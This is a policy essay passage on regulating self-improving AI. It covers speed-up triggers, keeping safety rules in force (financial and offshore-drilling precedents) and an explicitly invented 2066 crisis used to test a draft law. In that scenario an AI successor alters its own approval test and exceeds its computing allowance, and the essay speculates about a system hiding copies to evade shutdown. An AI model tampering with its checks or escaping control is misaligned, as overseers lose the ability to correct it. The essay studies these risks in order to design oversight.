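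A separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have the government collect information. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it after the attack on Hugging Face. It would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems can develop later models. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work they complete without human review and the methods behind those estimates. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office, presents this as an addition to existing testing agreements between companies and the government. A developer that never signed such an agreement might therefore not have to disclose anything.

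### How to design a trigger

Suppose a law sets a limit at a twofold speed-up, and a developer's quarterly readings for one year are 1.0, 1.6, 2.3 and 2.1. Whether the developer crosses the limit depends on how the law combines the readings.

| Rule | When the limit applies |
|---|---|
| One reading of 2 or more | Third quarter |
| Two such readings in a row | Fourth quarter |
| An average of 2 or more for the year | Never, because the average is 1.75 |

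The yearly average includes the slow first quarter, so it doesn't show that research ran at more than twice its old speed for the second half of the year. An average of the latest four quarters would be a little better. If the next reading were 2.1 again, that average would be just over 2, and the limit would apply one quarter later than under the two-in-a-row rule.

Relying on a single reading gives the fastest warning but also the most false alarms. Suppose the true speed-up is 1.8 all year, and the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each reading then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly reaching 2, and the chance of at least one false alarm over four quarters is about 50 percent. If the law requires two readings in a row, that chance falls to about 7 percent. Requiring a second reading works only if the errors are independent. If the developer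 uses the same misleading survey every quarter, it may get the same wrong answer each time, and a second reading adds little.

Waiting one more quarter reduces false alarms but delays action. At a speed-up of 2.3, a developer makes about seven months of ordinary progress in those three months. Producing the readings also takes time, and METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If every reading took that long after the quarter ended, officials would get the third-quarter figure in mid-December and the fourth-quarter figure in mid-March. If a new generation appeared every ten days, about nine more would arrive between those dates.

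Legislators also have to decide who has the burden of proof when a measurement is uncertain. Suppose each reading in the example could be wrong by 0.4 in either direction. If the developer has to show that its speed-up is below 2, it can't do so in the second quarter, when the true figure could be as high as 2.0. If officials have to prove that the speed-up is at least 2, they can't do so in any quarter, because even the highest reading could mean a true figure of 1.9. The four readings could therefore trigger the limit in the second, third or fourth quarter, or not at all. The burden of proof probably matters more than whether the limit is 2 or 2.5, though legislators are likely to spend more time debating the number.

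A law could use different triggers for different requirements. A first reading of 2 or more could require the developer to preserve its records and let an outside team repeat the measurement within a few weeks. Neither step would be much of a burden if the alarm turned out to be false. If the outside team confirmed the reading, or the next reading was also too high, the developer would need official approval before using a new successor to help build the next one. Losing human control over an approval test should immediately trigger the same requirement, whatever the speed-up, because a developer cannot rely on a test that its own models can change.

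Chan and colleagues recommend looking at measures together, since one can make up for another's weaknesses. They would be especially concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work. A trigger based on both trends could apply while the speed-up was still 1.6. It would also be harder to game, because hiding defects would require different people to falsify different records.

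The law also has to say when to lift the restriction on a developer. It would be safer to lift it once the developer has shown that people can still check its successor systems at the higher speed. A fall in the speed-up below 2 would be a weaker test, because the restriction would itself slow the research, and the lower reading might show only that the restriction was working.

### Are the measures ready?

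The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the most important requirements in a proposal for federal AI rules relied on methods that "do not yet exist", including ways to measure recursive self-improvement. It expected the methods to take several years to develop. This is a good objection to a strict limit on the speed-up today, given the two answers Anthropic gave in November.

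That objection is weaker against collecting data. CSET thinks that collecting existing indicators more systematically could already give a much clearer picture, though it warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. A legislature could require the figures first and set the limit after a year or two of data. The main drawback is that research might cross any sensible limit in the meantime. Rules on the approval test don't have to wait, because officials can check whether a named person can refuse a successor without new measurement methods.

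### Would limits help rival countries?

President Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition and has resisted anything that might hinder it, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Self-improvement makes the worry about falling behind more serious. If research runs 2.3 times faster than it used to, a developer that pauses for three months loses about seven months of progress at the old pace, which could be most of its lead. Anthropic agrees that a pause by one company would simply change who leads, but it wants a system that would let developers in several countries slow down together and verify that the others had done so.

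In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement backing that kind of cooperation. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Those tools would include reliable measures, since no government would agree to a joint limit without a way to check the other side's figures. Collecting the measures at home first would make a later agreement easier and barely slow anyone down.

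A government can also protect a lead by restricting what its rivals can buy. In late 2026 Congress was considering a permanent ban on sales of the most advanced chips to China. Such controls may be weaker than they look. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. A short pause is less risky than the president suggests if rivals can't get enough chips, but if they can, a limit in one country is harder to justify without an agreement.

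### Can officials see inside the companies?

Most of the relevant work happens on private computers and may become harder to follow. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing."

AI research can leave a better record than human research. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems log their work extensively, and that companies can monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical and unacceptable with human staff. The difficulty is getting this evidence to someone outside the company. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence, such as attempts by AI systems to subvert controls, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Outsiders can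 also roughly estimate how companies divide their computing and how many researchers they employ. A large gap between those estimates and a company's own report would be a reason to send an auditor.

Evaluators with employee-level access can check much more, and METR's staff already have such access at Anthropic. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, doubts that access is enough, arguing in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". An automatic trigger would be one such tool, because the evaluator's findings would have legal consequences even if the company disagreed with them.

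Employees are another source, and they may notice that an approval has become a formality long before the change affects any figure. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the July version dropped the whistleblower protections in the sponsors' earlier draft. The bill would still let anyone report an incident to the government in confidence, but without those protections an engineer who did so could lose her job.

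## Keeping the rules in force after attention fades

If Congress passed a law with triggers like these, developers would have years to weaken it after the public stopped paying attention. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that the battle over a reform continues after the law passes.

### Four ways to lose a safety regime

A legislature can repeal a rule, but a regime can also fail while every word of the law remains in force.

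| What goes wrong | What is left | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal: legislators remove the rule | Nothing, or a weaker rule | In 1999 Congress ended the separation of ordinary banking from share dealing that it had imposed in 1933 |
| Underfunding: the regulator can't afford to enforce the rule | The text and a small staff | Officials receive incident reports but have nobody to read them |
| Capture: the regulator comes to serve the industry | The text, the staff and the budget | Before 2010, some American offshore inspectors accepted meals and football tickets from oil companies |
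| Drift: the technology moves past the rule | The text, and perhaps full compliance with it | A 1986 privacy law let police read emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, because hardly anyone then stored email for that long |

Drift is the hardest to notice because nobody has to break the law or vote to change it. For example, California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations could stop covering dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, it would fall to about a thousandth of the original amount after ten years and about a millionth after twenty.

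### Which reforms last

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows several American reforms after they became law. Kelman's review, *How to sustain reforms* (2008), explains that Patashnik chose reforms that were meant to benefit the general public, had no powerful interest group behind them, and often had one against them. AI safety rules would probably be in the same position.

Airline deregulation lasted. In 1978 Congress began removing the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over fares and routes, and the board closed in the mid-1980s. New airlines entered the market, and the existing ones spent heavily to reorganise their routes around large hubs. To bring the old system back, an airline would have had to persuade Congress to rebuild the agency, over the objections of competitors that owed their existence to its closure.

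The tax reform of 1986 did not last as well. Congress removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but its committees kept their power to grant new ones, and lobbyists kept asking for them. Over the following years Congress raised the rates and added more breaks.

Patashnik concludes that a reform is more likely to last if it creates groups that would lose from repeal, leads companies to make investments that depend on the new rules, and breaks up the institutions that ran the old system. Opponents of the reform then face new defenders and have fewer allies in government. Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) adds that the public often comes to accept an established law as a permanent part of American policy.

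Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, has an unusually strong group of defenders. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits. But people whom an AI safety rule saves from a disaster never find out, so they are unlikely to organise to defend it.

The rules' most reliable defenders would probably be people who make money from them, such as auditors, insurers and security companies. Developers that had already paid to comply might also defend the rules, to stop cheaper rivals from avoiding the expense. But these groups would defend a useless rule as energetically as a good one, because an auditor, for example, earns the same fee whether or not the audit makes anyone safer.

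*How long do policy changes matter*, a forum post summarising a study of referendums, questions Patashnik's explanation. It finds that policies persist mainly because people stop thinking about them after the vote, and finds no evidence that policies create their own support over time. If that is right, an AI law could stay on the books for decades without organised defenders. But legislators who never think about the law would have little reason to fund it properly or update it.

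### Romano and Coffee on laws made in a crisis

American legal scholars have argued for years over whether laws made in a financial crisis should be allowed to last. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. President George W. Bush signed it 35 days after WorldCom disclosed its fraud. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 followed the 2008 global financial crisis.

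Roberta Romano of Yale Law School thinks both laws were largely misguided. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), she argues that legislators must be seen to act before anyone understands a crisis, so they adopt proposals that specialists had prepared for other problems. Her main example is section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which requires companies to assess their internal controls, the checks that keep their accounts accurate, and to have an outside auditor confirm the assessment. Congress copied it from a 1991 law on banks, and she says nobody considered whether it would suit public companies of every size.

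Such mistakes are hard to correct, because a repeal has to get through both chambers of Congress and past the president. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from section 404's auditor requirement. Romano also objects to leaving the difficult decisions to agencies, because she thinks it lets legislators take credit for a law and blame the agencies if it fails. Dodd-Frank called for 400 sets of rules and 87 studies, and agencies had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary.

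Romano would put a sunset clause in every such law, so that it expired after five or six years unless Congress renewed it. A panel of independent experts would judge the law against criteria written into it and recommend renewal, revision or repeal. A fee on the industry could pay for the panel. If congressional committees ignored the recommendation, the full chamber would automatically vote on it.

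John Coffee of Columbia Law School thinks a sunset clause would let the industry get the law repealed. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) starts from the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Banks therefore usually defeat investors and the public. A crisis briefly reverses this, because public anger makes it worthwhile for ambitious politicians to organise everyone else. Once the anger fades, agencies write weak rules and enforce them half-heartedly, and eventually Congress cuts back the law. Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve". If he is right, a law that must be renewed after six years will come up for renewal when its supporters are weakest.

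According to Coffee, rules against financial collapse are also hard to keep in force because they restrict lending, and borrowers on the left and the right like easy credit. AI rules could meet the same resistance if they delay a model that hospitals, programmers and investors are waiting for.

Romano replies that Coffee overlooks other organised groups. Labour unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby all the time, and businesses often disagree with each other. She adds that if industry quietly controls the agencies, it should find a public review in Congress harder to control. *After Dodd-Frank* (Ziegler and Woolley, 2015), a study of how agencies wrote the new rules, supports part of her reply. It found that small reform organisations had joined with other groups in a "stability alliance", which kept the industry from dominating as much as it had after earlier reforms.

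Coffee and Romano also disagree about the 1933 separation of banking and share dealing, which Congress kept for 66 years. Coffee treats its long survival as a success, whereas Romano cites it as a law that took decades to repeal after people widely agreed it was flawed.

In a later presentation, Romano (2024) reported that financial crises are associated with legislation, and that laws passed after them have a significantly different regulatory impact from other laws. The first finding supports her account of when Congress acts, but the second doesn't show that laws passed after crises are worse. Her account of the Basel accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, suggests that haste is only part of the problem. Expert regulators spent six years negotiating the second accord without a crisis pressing them, yet the accords still encouraged banks to hold mortgage-related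 assets, which lost much of their value in the 2008 crisis.

### What happened to Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 404 was expensive at first. Larger companies in an industry survey reported an average first-year cost of more than $4 million, but by 2007 the average in a similar survey was about $1.7 million. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of 120 research papers on the Act, reports that its costs burdened smaller companies most but declined over time, partly because regulators changed how they applied the Act. In surveys, people familiar with the Act said it had improved financial reporting.

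The D&O Diary's *Looking at the Costs and Benefits of SOX* (2014) summarises the review as finding that many of the disasters critics predicted never happened, but that it is also hard to show the Act did more good than harm. Every large American company had to comply at about the same time, so researchers have few similar companies not subject to the Act to compare them with. An AI law that applied to every frontier developer at once would be equally hard to evaluate. A legislature could improve the evidence by introducing some duties at different times for different companies.

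The Act survived almost intact, which doesn't fit neatly with either Romano's argument or Coffee's. Officials and Congress reduced its worst costs without a sunset clause, though more slowly than Romano would like. Coffee's cycle predicts that industry would wear the Act away, but this did not happen. Patashnik's account better explains why the Act lasted. Accounting firms earned fees from the new audits, and large companies had already paid to build their control systems. The Act also created a new regulator of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which replaced much of the profession's self-regulation and collects its money from the companies whose accounts it protects.

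The board's supporters still had to defend it in 2025, 23 years after the Act, when the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it. The provision did not get through the Senate.

### What happened to Dodd-Frank

Dodd-Frank fits Coffee's cycle better. It required regulators to limit bankers' incentive pay, but they had adopted no such rule by 2018, according to Coffee's *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018). Under the law of 24 May 2018 that gave Americans free credit freezes after the Equifax breach, banks automatically faced the strictest supervision only at $250 billion in assets, up from $50 billion. Coffee accepted that $50 billion had probably been too low, but warned that $250 billion might be too high.

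Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Its chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015. In March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and the bank failed the next morning. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, reviewed the failure and blamed the bank's managers first, but also its own supervisors and the looser rules that followed the 2018 law. It estimated that in December 2022 the bank would have had about 9 percent less in easily sold assets than the earlier rules required.

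That shortfall might have forced the bank to act three months before it failed. But rising interest rates had caused its losses, and the Federal Reserve's stress tests at the time mostly assumed falling rates. The stricter rules could have missed the main danger, so the failure is only moderate evidence that the 2018 changes did harm.

A sunset clause could also have ended Dodd-Frank. With a six-year limit, the law would have expired in July 2016, when its Republican opponents controlled both chambers of Congress. Either chamber could have ended the whole law by failing to renew it. Because the law was permanent, opponents had to pass a bill through both chambers to change it, which in practice took 60 votes in the Senate. A 2017 House bill that would have dismantled much of Dodd-Frank never got through the Senate. A narrower law passed there in 2018 with 67 votes.

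A law that has to be renewed can lapse even when the industry it regulates supports it. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorised security rules with an expiry date for plants that store dangerous chemicals. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend them, and the chemical industry wanted them to continue. But one senator objected to a quick Senate vote, and the rules lapsed.

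Canada's experience is more favourable to Romano. Its main banking law has an expiry date, usually about five years ahead, and Parliament has repeatedly renewed or extended it. Canadian banks also came through 2008 better than most. But a Canadian government usually controls the House of Commons, so it can renew a law it wants. Sunset clauses are much riskier in the United States, where either chamber of Congress can block a renewal.

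### Deepwater Horizon, 2010 to 2026

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, and eleven people died. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and blades on the seabed that should have sealed the well, failed to cut cleanly through the drill pipe, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

The regulator, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and inspected their operations for safety. Officials who wanted more leases and more revenue therefore worked for the same agency as those who might have to stop the drilling.

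In May 2010 the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency split up. By October 2011 the department had three bodies in its place: an office for revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management for leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement for safety. The House passed a broader bill on offshore drilling in the summer of 2010, but the Senate never voted on it. The split therefore rested on a secretary's order, which a later secretary could reverse.

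The department issued some new safety rules quickly but did not finish its main well-control rule until April 2016, six years after the explosion. The rule required stronger blowout preventers with two sets of cutting blades, and a complete inspection of the equipment every five years. Outside inspectors approved by the regulator would check it.

In May 2019, three years after the rule was issued, President Trump's first administration changed 68 of the rule's 342 provisions. Among other things, it relaxed the requirements for monitoring wells from shore and stopped requiring the regulator to approve the outside inspectors. Most of the rule survived, including the requirement for two sets of blades. In 2023 President Biden's administration tightened some provisions again.

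By 2026 few people in Congress were paying attention. On 3 April the Interior Department announced a plan to reunite the leasing and safety bureaus. *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026) reports that some legislators seemed not to have heard of it nearly two weeks later. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, signed the order on 10 July, creating the Marine Minerals Administration and ending a separation that had lasted less than fifteen years.

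The Interior Department's order *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* justifies the merger on the grounds that the two bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems and often worked from the same cities. Revenue collection stays separate, and the safety rules remain in force. The order also argues that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed failures by companies, not the way the old agency was organised.

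*Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement from the environmental group NRDC, replies that an independent commission had found dangerous conflicts of interest in combining leasing with safety. The statement says the department split the agencies on the commission's recommendation. However, Salazar gave his first order before the commission reported in January 2011. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated the regulator after the spill also see a safety risk.

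Nobody has shown that the division made drilling safer. In 2016 Congress's audit office found that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. But the merger puts one director in charge of both expanding leasing and enforcing safety. The same order asks the director to advance the administration's priority of "energy dominance", so it is reasonable to worry that the director will put leasing ahead of safety.

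The agency's funding may matter more than how it is organised. According to Energy Central's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, the merged agency will manage a large expansion of oil leasing and the start of offshore mining, while the department plans to cut its staff and funding in the next budget. The rules on blowout preventers remain in force, but they will matter less if the agency has too few inspectors.

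Other offshore rules have changed repeatedly. Companies must show that they can pay to remove their old platforms, and some must post a bond. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations each changed these requirements, and in March 2026 the department proposed another revision. The law firm Bracewell calls it the "latest pendulum swing" in *BOEM Proposes To Loosen Supplemental Financial Assurance Requirements* (2026). Mondaq's *Move To Cut Red Tape For Offshore Oil And Gas Industry* reports that the proposal would reduce the required guarantees by about $6.2 billion, while removing all active offshore facilities would cost $35 billion to $41 billion. Anchondo (2026) reports in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* that in August the department also proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling, the second such attempt under President Trump.

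Such reversals also weaken the next set of rules. A company that expects the next administration to withdraw a requirement has reason to spend as little as possible on complying, so it never makes the investment that would give it a stake in keeping the rule. The same could happen with AI if presidents of different parties alternately imposed and cancelled safety rules by executive order. A statute takes longer to pass, but it would give developers more reason to build lasting safety systems.

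### Money, leaders and staff

The commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster recommended that oil companies pay fees to fund their regulator, and that the head of a new safety agency serve a fixed term. Congress adopted neither, but both could be useful for an AI regulator.

A fee on developers would protect a regulator's funding better than an annual budget, but could make the regulator depend on the companies it oversees. Suppose an AI regulator costs $400 million a year and one developer pays 40 percent of that. If the regulator stopped that developer's business, it could lose $160 million in fees. Basing the fee on each developer's revenue from the previous year and keeping a reserve would reduce the problem.

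Companies can also gain influence when a fee has to be renewed. Drug companies have paid the FDA to review their products since 1992, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over how fast its reviews will be. A permanent fee would avoid that negotiation, but it would also take away legislators' simplest way to discipline a regulator that abused its powers.

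Even when an agency is funded outside the annual budget, legislators can cut its funding by changing the law. Dodd-Frank created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and let it draw its money from the Federal Reserve, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

A fixed term of six years or so would let a regulator's head serve beyond the next presidential election. The term offers little protection if the president can dismiss the head at any time. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could do this to the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, despite the director's five-year term. A board whose members leave in different years would slow a complete change of leadership, unless the president could dismiss them too. A secure term could also keep a bad leader in office for years and delay changes to AI policy that voters elected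 a government to make.

An AI regulator also needs people who can tell when a developer's explanation is wrong, and developers pay such people far more than most governments do. Congress could exempt the regulator from ordinary civil service pay rules, as it has done for several financial regulators. The chair of the auditors' oversight board has earned more than $600,000 a year, well above the president's salary. High pay attracts political criticism and may be resented by other public employees. It also doesn't prevent capture, since an official may still hope for a better-paid job at a developer. Banning officials from taking such jobs for a year or two after leaving would help, but some good candidates would then refuse to join.

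### Reviews and thresholds

A legislature can review a law regularly without letting it expire. It could adopt Romano's expert panel, written criteria and compulsory vote, but keep the law in force if the vote failed. For an AI law, the panel might ask how many serious faults inspectors found, which incidents developers failed to report, and how much compliance cost smaller companies. Taub (2015), in *Regulating in the Light*, suggests "sunlight hearings" after a crisis as another way to revive public interest.

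The main drawback of reviewing a law that has no expiry date is that legislators can ignore the findings, so a bad rule may survive, as Romano fears. Reviews also take up the time of experts the regulator needs for inspections. A review every three years and after any serious incident would probably be frequent enough for all rules except emergency stop orders.

Technical thresholds need to change more often than that. Under California's AI law, a state agency recommends changes to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature must pass them. A legislature could instead let the regulator change a threshold itself within fixed limits. For example, it might allow the regulator to lower the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to as little as 10^24, after publishing its evidence and giving legislators 90 days to object. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year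 and the regulator lowered the threshold to match, it would reach that limit in a little under seven years, and legislators would have to decide what to do next. If the computing needed halved every six months, this would happen in about half the time.

But the regulator might not use the power. The 2018 banking law let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank was in that range when it failed, but the Federal Reserve had chosen to apply relatively light rules to banks like it. An AI law could require the regulator to publicly explain, every year, any decision to leave a threshold unchanged.

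A regulator that changes a threshold can bring new companies under the law without a vote by elected officials. Companies may also find it easier to influence a technical proceeding than a debate in Congress. Limits on the regulator's discretion reduce these problems, but if the limits are too strict, the threshold will soon be out of date again.

Together, these provisions could leave a newly elected government facing a regulator with its own money, a leader the government did not choose and the power to decide which companies the law covers. That would help good rules survive a loss of public interest, but it would also make bad ones harder for voters to overturn. Since rules written soon after an AI failure will probably contain mistakes, it makes sense to give the strongest protection to the regulator's funding, its access to developers' records and its power to inspect. Legislators could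 then use an ordinary vote to change how strict the rules are, and a later government that wanted to tighten them again would still have a working regulator.

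## A worked example: an invented crisis in 2066

The 2066 crisis is invented. It provides specific facts for testing a draft law, but it is not evidence of how likely such a crisis is.

A licensed laboratory runs an AI system that builds a successor every 10 days, and each successor builds the next. Under the licence, each successor must pass an approval test before it takes over and may use only a fixed amount of computing power.

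| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10, 20 and 30 | The first three successors pass the test. |
| 40 | The fourth successor alters the test. |
| 50, 60 and 70 | The fifth, sixth and seventh successors pass the altered test, although they exceed their computing allowance. |
| 71 | Shared computing services fail. The failure disrupts power and hospital systems in 11 countries for six days, kills 4,100 people and costs $900 billion. |
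| 80 | The eighth successor passes and takes over. |
| 88 | Officials stop the system. |

Investigators later find that the laboratory has lost the records of two generations. They also learn of a similar near miss in 2064, which nobody reported because the law covered only released systems.

### A fast report or an early one

If the laboratory realises on day 71 that its system is involved, a 72-hour deadline requires a report by day 74, six days before the eighth successor, while a 15-day deadline allows the report to come as late as day 86, six days after that successor.

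However, a laboratory may need time to connect a failure with its own system. OpenAI took a week to do so after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The table shows the effect a similar delay would have in 2066. It also includes the 48-hour deadline that California's experts recommended in November 2026, according to CalMatters.

| Deadline | Report arrives if the laboratory makes the connection on day 71 | Report arrives if it makes the connection on day 78 |
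|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | Day 73 | Day 80 |
| 72 hours | Day 74 | Day 81 |
| 15 days | Day 86 | Day 93 |

A week's delay would therefore make even the 72-hour report too late to stop the eighth successor. The law could reduce this risk by requiring the company that supplies the computing to report as well. That company would know on day 71 that its services had failed, and which customer had been exceeding its allowance.

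Even a report on day 74 would come too late for many of the victims. If the deaths were spread evenly over the six days, half of the victims, about 2,050 people, would have died by the start of day 74, so an immediate stop could save at most the other half.

A report about the excess computing would be much more useful. The fifth successor exceeded its allowance from day 50, so a report due within 72 hours would arrive by day 53, and even one due within 15 days would arrive by day 65, six days before the failure. In this case, whether the law requires a breach of the computing limit to be reported matters more than the deadline, though legislators would probably argue about the deadline.

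A report in 2064 would have given officials two years' warning. The law at that time had a gap like the one Broadband Breakfast identified in the AI Kill Switch Act, which might not cover unreleased models. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, said in December 2026 that laboratories' internal models are sometimes weeks or a couple of months ahead of what the public knows. He added that these models may be the most dangerous because they are the most capable. At ten days per generation, a two-month lead would mean six successors.

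### What to stop and what to keep

On day 71, officials know only that shared computing has failed while a self-improving system was running on it. They could bar the eighth successor and cut the system back to its computing allowance. Closing the data centres would be a mistake, because hospitals and power companies need the same machines to recover. The disruption costs $150 billion a day on average, so if the narrower order cost $3 billion a day, it would be worth trying with any chance above 2 percent of ending the disruption.

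Once the evidence points to the system, officials should isolate every successor from the fourth onwards. The laboratory will want to resume work with the third, but investigators should examine it before anyone uses it again because it built the fourth. They should do so even though the third passed an unaltered test and did nothing known to be wrong.

Before switching anything off, the laboratory should copy the original system and all eight successors, every version of the test with its editing history, the computing records and the staff approvals. The damage from the two lost sets of records depends on which generations they describe. If they cover the third and fourth, investigators could still learn from the editing history that the test changed on day 40, but they might never learn why the fourth successor changed it. Losing the records of the first and second would do less damage.

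Ending the order is harder. California's 2026 recommendations would have officials use the least restrictive measure that works and lift a shutdown order once the imminent danger has passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. In 2066, the laboratory could argue that the danger had passed on day 77, when the hospitals were working again. But the seventh successor would still be running, and the eighth would take the altered test three days later.

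Gruetzemacher warns that if officials restore services before they remove the threat, they return to the conditions that existed before the stop. A hostile system might, for example, hide pieces of itself on household devices, along with a program that watches the news and restarts it when officials relax. Nobody has shown that a system can do this, but officials could plan for it by ending the order only when:

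- the approval test is on a machine that the system can't reach;
- the computing limit has worked in a trial;
- investigators have searched every machine the system had permission or passwords to use;
- a successor built from a generation that investigators have cleared has passed the restored test.

The search has to have a stated limit because nobody can prove that no copy exists anywhere.

### Three explanations for the altered test

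Investigators might reach any of three conclusions about why the fourth successor altered the test and nobody noticed.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Rule it favours | What that rule could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test was weak | Earlier systems could also have edited it, and outsiders can easily fool it | The regulator keeps the test and improves it | A system that behaves well only during tests |
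| The laboratory was trying to keep a schedule | Staff approved results within minutes, and managers refused requests for more time | A minimum wait between successors, with penalties for managers | A fault that staff would not find even with more time |
| The system acquired an aim in training | Copies of later successors also seek extra computing in unrelated tasks | Official approval of training methods | A careless test, or staff who approve results without reading them |

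The laboratory would probably blame the test if the regulator had approved it, while the regulator would probably blame the laboratory's schedule. All three explanations could be partly true.

Research from 2026 gives some support to the idea that the fourth successor acquired its aim in training. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training methods produce models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If that were still true in 2066, retraining the successor whenever it tampered with a test could teach it to tamper where nobody was looking. But systems built forty years later may not learn in the same way, so investigators would still need to test this explanation.

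With two generations of records missing, the investigators may never learn which explanation is correct, but legislators can still choose rules that help in all three cases. If the computing supplier enforces the allowance, a successor that passes a weak test can't use more than its share, a manager in a hurry can't waive the limit, and a system that seeks more computing has to break into a second company to get it. Backup systems for hospitals would save lives whatever made the shared services fail. Outside storage of records, reporting of internal near misses and a power to stop a whole series of successors would also help in every case.

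A rule that addresses only one possible explanation can still be worthwhile if it is easy to carry out. Moving the test to a machine that no AI system can edit would take little effort, so it could be worth doing even if the test turned out not to be the main problem.

### A draft law in ten clauses

| Clause | Reason | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. This Act covers any AI system that does a substantial part of the work of building its successor, whether or not anyone has released it. | The 2064 near miss involved an unreleased system, so nobody had to report it. | "Substantial part" is vague, and a laboratory can describe its research as something else. |
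| 2. The regulator keeps the approval test, and no AI system may edit it. A successor without a passing result may not take over. | The fourth successor was able to alter the test. | Officials may write a worse test than the laboratory would, and every laboratory would then depend on it. |
| 3. The company that supplies the computing measures each system's use and cuts off anything above the allowance. | The excess began 21 days before the failure. | A laboratory that owns its data centre would be policing itself. |
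| 4. A successor may not build another until 60 days after it passes the test and a named person has approved it. | Nobody can examine a new system properly in ten days. | Laboratories in countries without the rule could get ahead. |
| 5. The laboratory and its computing supplier must each report a suspected incident, near miss or breach of the allowance within 72 hours. | The supplier may notice a problem before the laboratory does. | Officials may receive thousands of trivial reports. |
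| 6. Before a successor starts work, the laboratory deposits a sealed copy of it and its records with an outside custodian. | The laboratory lost the records of two generations. | Thieves would have one place to look for many dangerous systems. |
| 7. The regulator may immediately stop a system and any related system. A court hears challenges within five days. The order ends when the laboratory meets published conditions. | The system ran for 17 days after the failure. | Frightened officials may stop a sound system and set conditions that nobody can meet. |
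| 8. An independent board investigates serious incidents and assigns no blame. The regulator must answer its recommendations in public. | The regulator licensed the laboratory, so it can't fairly investigate its own decision. | Victims' families may think the board is protecting the people responsible. |
| 9. Hospitals and power companies must be able to work for ten days without shared computing. | People died because essential services depended on machines that failed. | Hospitals and their patients would pay for a risk that a laboratory created. |
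| 10. A fee on laboratories funds the regulator, which may adjust technical limits within a fixed range. Experts review the Act every three years. | Budgets shrink and technology changes. | A newly elected government would find the regulator hard to control. |

The waiting period in clause 4 comes from a real proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, includes speed limits on self-improvement among five principles for legislation. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily committed to 14. If each successor in 2066 still took ten days to build, the schedule would change as follows:

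| Wait before a successor may build another | Day the second successor is ready | Day the fourth successor is ready |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 |
| 14 days | 34 | 82 |
| 60 days | 80 | 220 |
| 90 days | 110 | 310 |

Any of these waits would have postponed the fourth successor until after day 71, but that successor might still have altered the test when it arrived. The wait helps only if people use it to examine the new system. Sellitto also said that a waiting period would need some means of verification. The outside deposit in the draft law could provide it, because the custodian would know the date each successor arrived.

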